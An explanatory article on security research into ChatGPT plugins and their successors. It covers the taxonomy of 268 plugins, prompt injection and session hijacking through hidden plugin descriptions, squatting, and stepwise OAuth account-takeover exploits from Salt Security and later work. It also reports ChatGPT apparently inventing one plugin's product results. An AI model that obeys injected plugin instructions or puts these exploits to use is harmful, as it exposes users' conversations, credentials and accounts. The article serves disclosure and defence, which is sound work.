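# Security flaws in ChatGPT plugins and their successors

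## What was a ChatGPT plugin, and whom did its user have to trust?

ChatGPT plugins were outside web services that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could call during a conversation. OpenAI introduced them in March 2023 and withdrew them in April 2024. Travel agencies, shops, software companies and individual programmers built them. A user who installed one could ask ChatGPT to look up flights, search a document or read files in an account on another service. OpenAI has since reused the name "plugin" for a different ChatGPT product.

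Security researchers took an early interest in plugins because they received parts of private conversations and some could act on users' accounts. Of the two best-known investigations, *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) classified the ways users, plugins and the platform could attack one another, and checked this taxonomy against 268 plugins. The other, *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024), described how researchers at Salt Security could take over accounts that users had linked to plugins. The researcher Johann Rehberger also published exploits in 2023 that worked through text ChatGPT read through a plugin.

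Plugins addressed a limitation of language models, which on their own can draw only on their training data and produce only text. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), compared plugins to "eyes and ears" that would give the model recent, personal or specialised information, and added that they could carry out limited actions at the user's request. Twelve outside organisations supplied the first plugins, among them Expedia, Slack and the travel search company Kayak. OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waiting list. In May 2023 it extended access to all paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers, with more than 70 third-party plugins on offer, according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023). The store held a little over 1,000 by the time it closed.

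### One request, from question to answer

Kayak's ChatGPT plugin, for example, consisted of two text files and a server. The first file, the manifest, described the plugin. The second, the API (application programming interface) specification, listed the requests that Kayak's server would accept from ChatGPT. The program that searched for flights was separate from both files and ran on Kayak's server.

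| Manifest field | What Kayak's entry held | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|
| `description_for_human` | A sentence about finding flights, stays and rental cars | The user |
| `description_for_model` | The same sentence | The model |
| `auth` | The method of authentication, if any | ChatGPT |
| `api` | The location of the API specification | ChatGPT |
| `legal_info_url` | A link to legal information | The user |

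The API specification listed an endpoint (a server address that performs one function) for flight searches. It included a short summary in plain English of what the endpoint did and a description of each piece of data in the request. According to the description of the departure airport or city, for example, Kayak would approximate the origin if the request left it out.

Suppose a user installed this plugin from OpenAI's store and switched it on for a new conversation. ChatGPT added the model-facing description and the list of endpoints to the model's context, the text the model uses to compose each reply. The user then asked about flights to Lisbon in May. The model matched the question to the plugin's description, selected the flight-search endpoint based on its summary, and filled in the request from the conversation. It could also add details the user had not typed, such as their country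 and state. OpenAI's servers sent the request to Kayak's, Kayak's program ran the search, and the model turned the results into an answer.

A plugin's description, written in ordinary prose, determined when the model called the plugin, and the endpoint's wording determined what data went with the call. If several plugins offered the same service, Iqbal and colleagues explain, the model called the one whose description best matched the request, or called all of them. In a conventional app store, a misleading description may deceive a customer, but it does not change which program the phone runs.

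Kayak's descriptions for the user and the model were identical except for a full stop. The format did not require them to match, and the one for the model could be up to 8,000 characters long. OpenAI's documentation, which a developer quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, stated that ChatGPT would receive this description in a message "invisible to end users". Separate descriptions were useful because a model may need detailed guidance that would bore a customer, but they also let a developer give the model instructions that the user would probably never see.

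A user could enable up to three plugins in one session, according to a guide from MIT Sloan, and they all shared the conversation. Whatever one plugin returned became part of the context the model used to decide what to do next, including whether to call another plugin. This made prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text from an outside source as instructions. For example, a web page could contain an instruction to fetch the user's email, and a model that read the page through one plugin might follow it by calling another. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents as text in the same context, and it has no reliable way to tell instructions from material it should only read.

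OpenAI knew before the launch that plugins could be dangerous. It said in its announcement that testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information they received.

### Who controlled what

Users chose which plugins to install and enable, including ones from outside the official store, and could remove them at any time. They also decided whether to link an account and wrote the prompts. After that, others made most of the decisions. The model selected the plugin and the data to send, and OpenAI's servers communicated with the developer's. Users and developers dealt with each other directly only in steps such as signing in.

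The developer wrote both files, ran the server and could update all of it. Once a request arrived, the developer had complete control over how to fulfil it and what happened to the data. A plugin might search for flights as promised and also record every query, and neither ChatGPT nor the user could tell from the reply.

OpenAI stood between the user and the plugin. It reviewed plugins for the store, supplied the sign-in screens, loaded plugin descriptions into the model's context and presented the results. It could reject or remove a plugin, but it could not control what the plugin's server sent back or make that server carry out a request honestly. MIT Sloan's guide advised caution about signing up with the services behind plugins because OpenAI did not verify those services directly.

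A person who asked ChatGPT about flights therefore relied on OpenAI to choose a plugin and send it the request sensibly, and on Kayak to handle that request properly. If they had enabled other plugins, they also relied on those plugins' developers and on whoever wrote any web page or document the plugins brought into the chat. This was easy to overlook because, as Carmel remarks, the familiar ChatGPT window gave users a feeling of consistency and security even though strangers had written the plugins.

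### OpenAI's rules in mid-2023

OpenAI set conditions for plugins, which Iqbal and colleagues collected from its documentation. Plugins had to communicate with ChatGPT over HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, and follow OpenAI's content policy and brand guidelines. They also had to use authentication if they acted on a user's behalf. Developers had to provide a confirmation step before any request that might alter the user's data. OpenAI reviewed plugins before admitting them to the store and said it would remove any that changed afterwards.

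Some limits were technical. OpenAI restricted a plugin's communication to its own root domain. The user identifiers it passed to developers lasted at most a day and did not carry over to another chat. OpenAI also recommended that developers cap the rate of requests, and offered them a list of its server addresses so they could block traffic from anywhere else.

HTTPS protected data on its way to the developer but did not limit what the developer did with it. OpenAI also left the confirmation step to developers, the people it was meant to restrain. The documentation required confirmation for POST requests, which web programs normally use to submit or change something. But Kayak's flight search also used a POST request, so the request type was a poor guide to whether an action was important. OpenAI had been stricter with its own web-browsing plugin, which could make only GET requests, which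 retrieve pages, and so could not submit forms.

The promise to remove altered plugins had a similar gap. OpenAI could compare a new manifest or specification with the old one, but a developer could rewrite the program on the server without changing either file. Iqbal and colleagues considered the rules a step in the right direction but insufficient. They understood that a single reviewer handled all published plugins, and they found plugins in their survey that did not comply.

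### Linking an account through OAuth

A flight search doesn't need access to the user's accounts, but a plugin that answers questions about private files does. Plugins got this access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow one service to act on their account at another without sharing the password. According to *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2024), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, OAuth does this by separating the program requesting access from the owner of the data.

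AskTheCode was a plugin that answered questions about a user's files on GitHub, a site where programmers store their code. It needed a connection to GitHub, and ChatGPT needed a connection to AskTheCode. Carmel describes the sequence, and OpenAI's authentication instructions, available in Chinese translation as *OAuth ChatGPT聊天插件认证*, fill in the later steps. A sound exchange went like this:

1. The user chose to install AskTheCode, and ChatGPT sent the user's browser to the plugin's website. The link carried a redirect URI, which was an address at ChatGPT, and a state parameter, a value that ChatGPT had generated for this attempt.
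2. AskTheCode created an account for the user on its own site and asked for permission to access the user's GitHub account. When the user agreed, AskTheCode stored the GitHub credentials.
3. AskTheCode generated an authorization code for the new account. It sent the browser back to the redirect URI with the code and the state parameter attached.
4. ChatGPT checked that the state parameter matched the one it had issued to that browser.
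5. ChatGPT sent the code to AskTheCode's server, together with an identifier and a secret that the developer had set for it. In return it received an access token, a longer-lasting credential.
6. ChatGPT attached the token to each later request. AskTheCode used it to find the right account, then used the stored GitHub credentials to read the files.

The authorization code is the sensitive item here. Carmel compares it to a password, because whoever gets it to ChatGPT first can use the account it represents. It also passes through the user's browser, which is more exposed than a direct connection between servers.

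The redirect URI determines where the plugin sends the code. Anyone can edit the link that contains this address, so the plugin has to check that the address matches the one ChatGPT registered before sending anything there. The state parameter ties the end of the exchange to the browser session that began it, so that ChatGPT can distinguish a user who is completing an installation from one who has clicked a link that somebody else prepared. This works only if the parameter's value is impossible to guess. OpenAI required plugin developers to support the state parameter, but Salt Security's researchers still found ways to attack the exchange.

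Linking an account also meant trusting more parties. The AskTheCode user relied on the plugin's developer to protect its ongoing access to private code. That developer had built the plugin with a framework from another company, PluginLab, which handled part of the sign-in and which the user may never have heard of.

### What replaced plugins

OpenAI introduced GPTs in November 2023. A GPT is a customised version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and reference files, and its maker can publish it for others to use. Actions, the part of a GPT that calls outside services, kept much the same structure as plugins, with an API specification and optional OAuth. At its developer conference on 6 November, OpenAI also removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen, Gizmodo reported.

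Users could no longer install plugins or start new chats with them from 19 March 2024. They could continue existing chats until 9 April, according to a notice that a member of OpenAI's forum relayed under the title *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. OpenAI attributed the decision to the popularity of GPTs, and its new store already had hundreds of thousands of them.

According to Drio's *What Are ChatGPT Apps?*, the next replacement, apps in ChatGPT, launched on 6 October 2025. An app connects ChatGPT to a service such as Google Drive or Slack, which makes it the nearest current equivalent of a 2023 plugin. Apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The developer runs an MCP server, which offers the model tools it can call, and OpenAI's developer documentation still specifies OAuth for linking users' accounts.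 The 2023 rules left confirmation to each developer, but OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes permission settings in ChatGPT itself that determine when it must ask before reading information or taking an action.

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI replaced its App Directory with a Plugin Directory (Tech Dev Notes, *ChatGPT Web*, 2026). Plugins in this new sense are packages that can contain apps, written instructions called skills, or both. Some do not connect to any outside service, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* schedules the retirement of GPTs for 11 December 2026, with an extension to 11 February 2027 for certain government and business workspaces.

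## What did the systematic evaluation of 268 plugins find?

Iqbal and colleagues began their taxonomy with attacks that earlier researchers had documented on the web, on phones and in smart homes, where outside developers also supply software. They then considered what users, plugins and the platform could each do in ChatGPT, and kept the attacks that still made sense there.

The researchers used attack trees, a common technique in computer security, to find new attacks. An analyst starts with something an attacker might want, such as control of another person's account, and works out the steps that could lead to it. The researchers assumed that no party could trust another, and that an outsider might break into any of them and act in its place. Even an honest travel company's plugin could be dangerous, because a criminal might take over its server. The three researchers met several times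 over two months to revise the list.

They also revised it by examining real plugins. They took the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, added a few later ones, and downloaded their manifests, API specifications and privacy policies. For each plugin they noted what it offered, whether it linked to accounts elsewhere and what data it collected. When these details suggested an attack, they installed the plugin and tried the relevant function in ChatGPT. The work ended on 31 July. On 1 August the store had 799 plugins, about three times as many as on 6 June.

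### The taxonomy and its counts

The finished taxonomy contains 16 attacker goals, divided among three attack surfaces. An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can reach a victim, and each of these lies between two kinds of party. The researchers gave plugin counts for 12 of the goals.

| Attack surface | Attacker's goal | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| Plugins and users | Manipulate users | 37 |
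| Plugins and users | Harvest user data | 35 |
| Plugins and users | Hijack a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Plugins and users | Hijack a user's machine | 2 |
| Plugins and users | Refuse service to users | 2 |
| Plugins and users | Overload a plugin with requests (user as attacker) | 1 |
| Plugins and platform | Hijack the platform or a chat session | 6 |
| Plugins and platform | Take prompts meant for a plugin (platform as attacker) | 1 |
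| Plugins and platform | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugins and other plugins | Take all prompts on a topic | 14 |
| Plugins and other plugins | Take another plugin's prompts | 12 |
| Plugins and other plugins | Influence prompts to another plugin | 2 |

Each number counts the plugins capable of a risky behaviour, whether or not the developer was malicious or anyone completed an attack. In a summary of the work, Iqbal and colleagues emphasised the word "could" and added that they had not assessed whether any plugin acted against its users. Bugs, careless practice and the design of ChatGPT could produce the same capability. For instance, any plugin linked to a user's GitHub account gives its developer access that a dishonest one could abuse.

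The rows also overlap. Copying another plugin's identity is a way both to hijack accounts and to take prompts, so one plugin may belong in two rows. Adding up the rows therefore does not give the number of risky plugins.

The researchers gave no count for the remaining four goals. These include the platform stealing data from plugins and partner plugins favouring each other, such as a flight service recommending dates when its partner hotel has rooms free. Such activity would happen on servers that the researchers could not inspect.

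### Passwords, conversations and personal data

Seven named risks illustrate the taxonomy. Credential exfiltration, where login details leave the user's control, has the most serious possible consequences. Two plugins, AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, helped users manage remote computers through SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for logging in to another machine. AutoInfra1 asked users to add its public key to the list of keys their server accepted and to tell it the server's address. Its developer could then log in to the server. ChatSSHPlug asked users for their password or private key.

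Some of this danger was inherent in the service, since managing a server requires access to it. Iqbal and colleagues considered the risk too obvious to need demonstrating. They objected that the platform offered users no safer way to grant access, such as OAuth, and so left them to hand over credentials that gave access to the whole machine.

The researchers used the term "history sniffing" for plugins that received whole conversations. One of these, PDF Exporter, turned a chat into a PDF. When the researchers tried it on a chat that contained login credentials, ChatGPT sent the plugin the whole chat, including the credentials. The plugin's privacy policy stated that it did not collect, store or share personal information, but its API specification contained nothing to restrict or remove such information. Reflect Notes, which let users "reflect" on their chats, advertised end-to-end encryption,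 but in the test ChatGPT sent it the conversation unencrypted. An export service has to receive the text it exports, but users of these two plugins had less protection than the developers' statements implied.

Other developers tried to limit the data they received, with little success. Clinical Trial Radar, which helped people find medical trials, used its description to tell ChatGPT to limit data collection and anonymise what users entered. The researchers did not see ChatGPT try to do so. The travel plugin Magic instructed ChatGPT that it did not need to ask for names or email addresses. When the researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and details of health problems, and then asked it to arrange a trip, ChatGPT included all of these in its request to Magic. The instruction covered only asking for information, and ChatGPT already had these details.

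These two cases are arguably more worrying than PDF Exporter because the developers had asked for less data. Written instructions to the model were a weak privacy control even when everyone involved meant well.

### How AMZPRO changed ChatGPT's language

AMZPRO helped people write product descriptions for Amazon. Its description for the model included an instruction for ChatGPT to always reply in English, which is understandable since the marketplace is mostly in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, and the researchers recorded a conversation without the plugin to confirm this.

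On 27 July 2023, the researchers enabled the AMZPRO plugin and asked ChatGPT, in Urdu, to write a product description for selling shoes on Amazon. ChatGPT replied in English without calling AMZPRO and offered a title for a pair of leather dress shoes. It continued to use English for the rest of the session.

AMZPRO's description stayed in the model's context whether or not the user needed the plugin. Its instruction to use English was not limited to AMZPRO's own work, and ChatGPT imposed no such limit, so the model followed it in every reply, without any involvement from the plugin's server. Iqbal and colleagues call this an LLM session hijack (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT). They warn that a hostile developer could use the same method to collect sensitive data or mislead the user.

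The experiment supports the first part of that claim better than the second. It compared the results with ordinary behaviour and changed only the plugin. However, the published example asked for an Amazon product description, which is what AMZPRO was for, so it is less striking than an unrelated question would have been. An instruction to use English is also harmless. A model might resist an order to collect passwords, which the researchers did not test. They established that a developer could change ChatGPT's replies without the user calling the plugin.

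ChatGPT could also misrepresent a plugin. The researchers enabled two shopping plugins, Uniket and Tira, asked for shoes, and said they had no preference between the two. ChatGPT sent requests to both and then displayed the same products for each. The links for Tira's products did not work, and Tira's website sold beauty and health goods. ChatGPT had probably made up Tira's results, although the researchers could not rule out a fault in the plugin. They classified this as the platform taking a plugin's prompts, a category that fits poorly because it was probably an accident. Still, a customer who followed the dead links might well have blamed Tira. Several developers had evidently encountered the problem, because they used their plugin descriptions to instruct ChatGPT not to make things up.

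### Squatting

Squatting on the web has long meant registering addresses that resemble a well-known company's. In the plugin store, a developer could squat by copying another plugin's identity or by writing a description that attracted requests meant for other plugins.

The store listed two plugins named Upskillr with the same manifest and API specification, but one belonged to upskillr.ai and the other to bestviewsreviews.com. The service they described matched the one on upskillr.ai's website. The bestviewsreviews.com server did not respond during the test, so the researchers could not determine whether the copy was malicious. They also found a pair of duplicate plugins named Scraper. A user who installed the wrong copy could have sent their data to a stranger, and a reviewer could have caught both cases by comparing files.

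The researchers use the term "functionality squatting" for a plugin description that draws requests meant for a particular service. Lexi Shopper recommended Amazon products and included the word "Amazon" in its description. ChatGPT called it even when the user asked for Amazon products and ruled out third-party services. In another test, the researchers enabled Tira alongside Jio, a third-party service for buying from several shops, including Tira's. When they told ChatGPT that they wanted to shop from Tira, it called Jio.

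Neither description was false. Lexi Shopper did recommend Amazon products, and Jio did sell from Tira's shop. A reviewer checking them for false claims would have found none, even though the model had overridden the user's stated choice.

Expedia's plugin description instructed ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use Expedia for "ANY" travel-related query. When the researchers installed the plugin with two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which service they preferred. They did not repeat the test with a neutrally worded description, so ChatGPT might have favoured the famous name even without the instruction. A vague description could also draw requests to the wrong plugin. Tira told users that it sold beauty products but left this out of its description for the model, and ChatGPT sent it requests for groceries.

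Ren (2025) notes in *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* that some developers also competed for users' attention by putting a meaningless "A" at the front of a plugin's name to move it up the store's alphabetical list. OpenAI prohibited the practice but did not eliminate it.

Squatting continued in later stores. Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, generated variations on the names of 1,000 leading apps and searched for them on six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They found 3,509 squatting apps and 9,575 cases of cloning. In the samples they examined, 18.7% of the squatting apps and 4.9% of the clones behaved maliciously, for instance by phishing or distributing malware. Most of the sampled copies were not shown to be harmful, but enough were that the unexplained second Upskillr looks like more than an untidy listing.

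### Broken rules and OpenAI's reply

Some plugins in the store appeared to break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI did not allow developers to charge for plugins, but PlaylistAI sent users to a payment page after a certain amount of use. Its description disclosed this. OpenAI also prohibited plugins from returning instructions to ChatGPT, but a plugin called AI Agents returned a field named "instructions". This rule mattered for security because plugin responses were one route for prompt injection.

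Other violations were trivial. OpenAI required correct grammar and banned the words "plugin" and "ChatGPT" from descriptions. A plugin called SEO misspelled "this" and "occurrence", and edX used both banned words. The spelling mistakes did not cause data loss, but a reviewer who missed obvious errors in a manifest was unlikely to catch a subtle instruction in one.

Iqbal and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI before publication. OpenAI thanked them and replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously. The two sides were partly talking about different things. OpenAI's reply was about the platform, but the three largest counts in the taxonomy all concern harm to users, who can give their server passwords to strangers even if OpenAI's own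 systems are safe.

At OpenAI's request, the researchers also reported problems with the model itself, such as hallucination and ignored instructions, through a separate channel. With plugins, these problems are hard to separate from security and privacy flaws. For example, the privacy failure in which ChatGPT sent a date of birth to Magic was caused by how the model interpreted a sentence.

The researchers also told the plugin developers. At least one developer had already reported its problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, but OpenAI had not done so. The paper does not name the developer or the problem, so the complaint is hard to assess, though it is consistent with the AMZPRO and Jio cases, where the deciding step took place inside ChatGPT.

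### A larger study with different questions

The evaluation relied on the judgement of three people who read files and tried out suspicious plugins. They could see what a plugin requested but not what its server did with the answer. They mounted no attacks and decided against submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review, in case it harmed real users. The evaluation covered only one company's platform, so its counts cannot establish that the issues are industry-wide, as Iqbal and colleagues thought they might be.

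*Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024) covered 1,038 plugins and used automated tests. Ren's master's thesis, which came out of the same project and has slightly different totals, describes the procedure. The software collected each plugin's store listing and used the link to its legal information to guess the address of its manifest. If it found the manifest, it read the API specification and sent requests directly to the plugin's server to see whether the server would answer an outsider who had not come through ChatGPT.

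The study found 368 exposed manifests, which it considered at risk of leaking developers' credentials, and 173 plugins with broken access control, meaning that their servers gave information to people who should not have had access to it. Another 69 gave the user and the model inconsistent information. OpenAI acknowledged the findings but considered them outside its scope.

OpenAI told developers to place the manifest at a standard public address, so its exposure matters only if the file contains something secret. According to Ren, 141 of the 173 plugins with broken access control required no authentication. That is reasonable for a flight search like Kayak's, which anyone can use on the company's website, but alarming for a service that holds private records.

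Another 24 plugins were clearly faulty because they required a token with each request but accepted an invalid one. Their developers probably believed that the token protected the data. The last eight accepted a valid token from an outsider. Ren's totals for refused requests vary between 159 and 173, so the figures for successful requests are more reliable.

The two studies examined different risks, so comparing them doesn't show whether plugins became safer or more dangerous. Iqbal and colleagues studied what a plugin could do to its users and competitors, while *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* examined what a stranger could get from a plugin's server. If AMZPRO had perfect access control, it would pass the second study's test even though it could still change ChatGPT's language. The first study might never flag an honest plugin with a badly configured server.

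### What the researchers recommended

Iqbal and colleagues advised platforms to trust outside developers less and to borrow defences from phones and web browsers. They proposed, among other things, that the platform host plugins' source code so that it could review every update. This would have closed the gap that let developers change a server's behaviour without changing the manifest. It would not have covered everything, because a hosted flight search, for example, would still need to query the airline's or agency's own systems.

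They also proposed permissions like those on a phone, where an app needs the user's consent to read contacts or use the camera. A useful permission would need to depend on context, since someone may want to share medical details with Clinical Trial Radar but not with a travel agent later in the same chat. OAuth already has a field for limiting access, called the scope, but Ren found that 47.9% of the OAuth plugins in the thesis's sample left it empty or unspecified.

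Isolation addresses the AMZPRO problem more directly. The shared context let plugins work together but also exposed each one to the others' text. The researchers suggested running every plugin in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the rest of the system, and defining a protocol for what information could pass between sandboxes. AMZPRO's instruction would then have applied only to AMZPRO's own work, and a hotel plugin could still have received the dates of a flight.

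None of these measures would have determined whether ChatGPT should send a request for Amazon products to Lexi Shopper. That depends on how the model interprets the user's request and the developer's description of the plugin, both written in ordinary prose. The researchers left the design of less ambiguous descriptions as an open problem.

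## How did flaws in OAuth let attackers take over accounts?

Between June and September 2023, Salt Security's researchers found flaws in the OAuth exchange that linked a plugin to a user's account. Each party in that exchange must make certain checks before it sends or accepts an authorization code, and OpenAI, PluginLab and several plugin developers had each left one out. Unlike many of the problems in the survey of 268 plugins, these flaws did not depend on how the model interpreted a description.

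| Where the flaw was | Missing check | Who had to fix it | Did the victim have to click? | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Did this browser session start the installation? | OpenAI | Yes | A malicious plugin in the victim's ChatGPT account, which could receive their chats |
| PluginLab | Does the person requesting a code own the account? | PluginLab | No | The victim's account with the plugin, including access to private GitHub files |
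| Charts by Kesem AI and other plugins | Is the redirect URI the one registered for this plugin? | Each plugin's developer | Yes | The victim's account with the plugin |

### A plugin the victim never chose

At the end of an installation, the plugin's website sent the user's browser back to ChatGPT through a link containing an authorization code. Carmel describes how an attacker could build a plugin, obtain a code from it for their own account, and put that code into such a link. The link led to ChatGPT's real website, so it looked trustworthy. If a victim clicked it while logged in, ChatGPT installed the attacker's plugin in the victim's account without asking for confirmation.

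The state parameter should have prevented this, but ChatGPT's values were not random, so an attacker could guess the right one. ChatGPT should have stored an unguessable value with the browser session at the start of each installation and rejected any code that came back without the same value. The attacker's link would then have failed, because a victim who had not started an installation would have had no stored value.

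The attack connects the victim to the plugin with the attacker's credentials, and the plugin can then receive data from the victim's chats. The attacker could write a plugin description telling ChatGPT to forward almost everything in a chat, and then read whatever reached the plugin's server, including any passwords. When the plugin was called still depended on the model, so the attacker could not be sure of receiving every message. The attack may look harmless because the attacker seems to be giving access away, and Carmel reports that many developers who use OAuth see no security issue in it.

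Attackers could exploit a legitimate plugin in the same way. For example, if an attacker linked a victim's ChatGPT to the attacker's own account at a note-taking service, the victim's notes would be saved to that account, where the attacker could read them.

In Carmel's description, the attack begins when the victim opens a link, and SC Media also reported that a click was necessary. This contradicts TechTarget's March 2024 article *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*, which suggested that the guessable value might have let attackers succeed without the victim clicking anything.

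### A code for anyone who asked

When someone installed AskTheCode, a GitHub plugin built with PluginLab's framework, their browser sent PluginLab a request for an authorization code. The request contained a member ID, and PluginLab returned a code for that member's account without checking that the request came from that member. An attacker could therefore replace the ID in their own browser's request with another member's and receive a code for that member's account.

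An attack took four steps:

1. The attacker worked out the victim's member ID from their email address.
2. The attacker began installing AskTheCode in their own ChatGPT account and intercepted the request to PluginLab.
3. They replaced their own member ID with the victim's, and PluginLab returned a code for the victim's AskTheCode account.
4. They let the installation continue. ChatGPT exchanged the code as usual, and the attacker could ask it to list the victim's private repositories (collections of code) and show files from them.

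The victim only had to have linked GitHub to AskTheCode earlier, because AskTheCode stored their GitHub credentials and would use them for whoever controlled the account. The victim did not have to click anything or be online. A correctly implemented state parameter would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker started and finished the installation in the same browser.

The member ID was the SHA-1 hash of the user's email address. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length that is difficult to turn back into the original text. But SHA-1 is public and always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who knew the victim's email address could calculate the ID without reversing the hash. PluginLab also had an endpoint that returned the member ID to anyone who supplied the email address.

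PluginLab needed to issue codes for an account only to someone who had logged in to it. Random member IDs would have been harder to guess but would not have fixed the flaw, because a member ID identifies an account without proving that the requester owns it.

According to Carmel, the flaw affected dozens of plugins built with PluginLab, including ScholarAI and KeyMateAI. An attacker's gains depended on what each plugin could access. AskTheCode was a serious case because private repositories may contain a company's unpublished code and, as SC Media pointed out, private keys to other systems.

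### Codes sent to the wrong address

Charts by Kesem AI did not check the redirect URI. An attacker could replace ChatGPT's address in the link to Kesem AI's sign-in page with their own server's address, then send the link to a victim. When the victim clicked, Kesem AI issued a code for the victim's account and sent it to the attacker.

The attacker still had to redeem the code, which normally required a secret that only ChatGPT and the plugin shared. But they could start installing the plugin in their own ChatGPT account and replace their own code with the victim's, and ChatGPT would redeem it for them. Security engineers call this authorization code injection.

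Salt found the same flaw in several other plugins. Some developers had noticed the danger but checked only the domain, the part of an address that identifies the website. On most websites, that check would at least have kept the code away from strangers, but all plugins received their codes at ChatGPT's domain. Their addresses differed only in the path, the part after the domain, which contained the plugin's identifier.

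If an honest plugin accepted any address on ChatGPT's domain, an attacker could change the path in the link to the one for their own malicious plugin. The honest plugin would find the correct domain and send the victim's code to ChatGPT. Carmel says only that the attacker could steal the code this way, but the remaining steps follow from the normal exchange. ChatGPT would treat the code as belonging to the malicious plugin and send it to that plugin's server, which the attacker controls, to redeem. A proper state check at ChatGPT should have stopped this, but ChatGPT's state values were guessable until OpenAI fixed them.

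Comparing the whole address character by character fixes the flaw. Each developer had to add this check separately, whereas a single fix protected all of PluginLab's customers.

### Disclosure and repairs

Salt discovered the flaw in ChatGPT on 25 June 2023 and sent OpenAI the technical details on 10 July. It found and reported the PluginLab and Kesem AI flaws in September. After all three companies had made repairs, Salt sent them a draft of its article on 27 February 2024 and published it on 13 March, six days before OpenAI stopped new plugin installations. Salt did not include the dates of the individual repairs in its timeline, so it is unclear how long users remained exposed.

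PluginLab told Salt that it had investigated immediately and that "no user data has been compromised", but gave no details of how it had established this. The attack used the same request as an ordinary installation, with a different member ID, so finding past misuse would have depended on how much PluginLab had logged. Salt's researchers told TechTarget they had seen no evidence of exploitation either. OpenAI did not respond to TechTarget's request for comment.

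Salt also asked OpenAI to improve its documentation for plugins and for Actions, the equivalent feature of GPTs. The instructions explained how to build the OAuth exchange but did not focus on security. Salt wanted them to stress checking the redirect URI, which several developers had failed to do. OpenAI could also have tested for this mistake during its review by giving each plugin a false redirect URI and seeing whether the plugin sent a code there.

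Salt sells API security, and its article invites readers to book a demonstration, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger sound large. There is little doubt that the flaws existed, because the companies fixed them. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, told TechTarget that redirect manipulation was real but "a well-trod problem" to be expected in new technology. Salt's commercial interest is a stronger reason for caution about its broader claim that the findings were relevant to any generative AI platform, since it had studied only ChatGPT. Later academic work tested more platforms.

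### When one platform connects many apps

In the best-known use of OAuth, a trusted company such as Google issues codes to less trusted apps that request them. Plugins reversed these roles. OpenAI requested the codes, and plugins from unknown developers issued them. In *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (USENIX Security, 2025), Luo, Wang and colleagues showed that this reversal makes new attacks practical. They studied what they call integration platforms, services such as Amazon Alexa and Microsoft Power Automate that connect one user to many outside apps.

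An attacker on such a platform can register an app. The platform may review the app first, but it doesn't control the app's server, so the attacker can make the server act harmlessly until the review is over.

A code does not indicate who issued it, so the platform that receives it has to decide which app's server should redeem it. Platforms used two methods, and each allowed a different attack. Some relied on the state parameter, which records the app that started the exchange. Others relied on the redirect URI, which normally identifies the app that finished it.

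On platforms that used the state parameter, an attacker could steal access to a victim's account on an honest app, such as Dropbox. When the victim began linking a malicious app, its sign-in page immediately forwarded the browser to Dropbox's, keeping the platform's state value. The request looked like a normal one from the platform, so Dropbox issued a code. If the victim had linked Dropbox before, Dropbox might not have asked for permission again. The code went back to the platform with a valid state value that pointed to the malicious app, so the platform sent the code to the attacker's server. Luo and colleagues call this cross-app OAuth account takeover.

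The state and redirect URI checks that had failed in Salt's cases could both be in place here. The state value was unguessable and matched the victim's session, and Dropbox sent the code to a correct address, but the platform still mixed up two apps.

Platforms that relied on the redirect URI were open to cross-app OAuth request forgery. The attacker obtained a code for their own account at an honest app. When a victim began linking the malicious app, that app sent the victim's browser to the honest app's redirect URI on the platform, with the attacker's code. The platform then linked the attacker's account to the victim's profile. As in the note-taking example, the victim's data went into an account that the attacker could read.

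The researchers' defence requires the same app to start and complete an exchange. The platform gives each app a unique identifier and records it in both the state parameter and the app's redirect URI. When the browser returns, the platform compares the two and stops if they differ. In the Dropbox example, the state parameter would identify the malicious app and the redirect URI would identify Dropbox. Individual apps cannot run this check, because only the platform has a record of which app it contacted first.

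### Tests on 18 platforms

Luo and colleagues tested 18 platforms with marketplaces open to outside developers. Their software linked two ordinary apps to test accounts, swapped the apps' identifiers in the returning link, and recorded whether the platform accepted the altered link. The researchers confirmed the results by attacking their own accounts and never put a malicious app in a public marketplace.

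Sixteen platforms were vulnerable, 11 to account takeover and five to request forgery. On nine of them, an attack needed only one click on a link, and the attacker did not have to distribute an app. The two secure platforms, Zapier and IFTTT, already compared the app identifiers.

Microsoft Power Automate, which automates office tasks, was among the worst cases. One click could give an attacker access to a victim's Outlook email, even if the victim had never used Power Automate, as long as they were signed in to a Microsoft account. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and redesigned the system.

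Two of the 18 were AI platforms that supported plugins, and both were vulnerable. One was ByteDance's Coze, where a single click was enough for an attack to succeed. The paper describes the other only as a leading LLM platform with 180 million weekly users. It gave each plugin its own redirect URI but issued no state parameter. Its engineers added one after the researchers' first report, but the platform remained open to request forgery until the researchers contacted them again. A state parameter alone therefore does not protect a platform with many plugins. It is unclear whether this platform was ChatGPT, which, according to Carmel, had a state parameter with guessable values.

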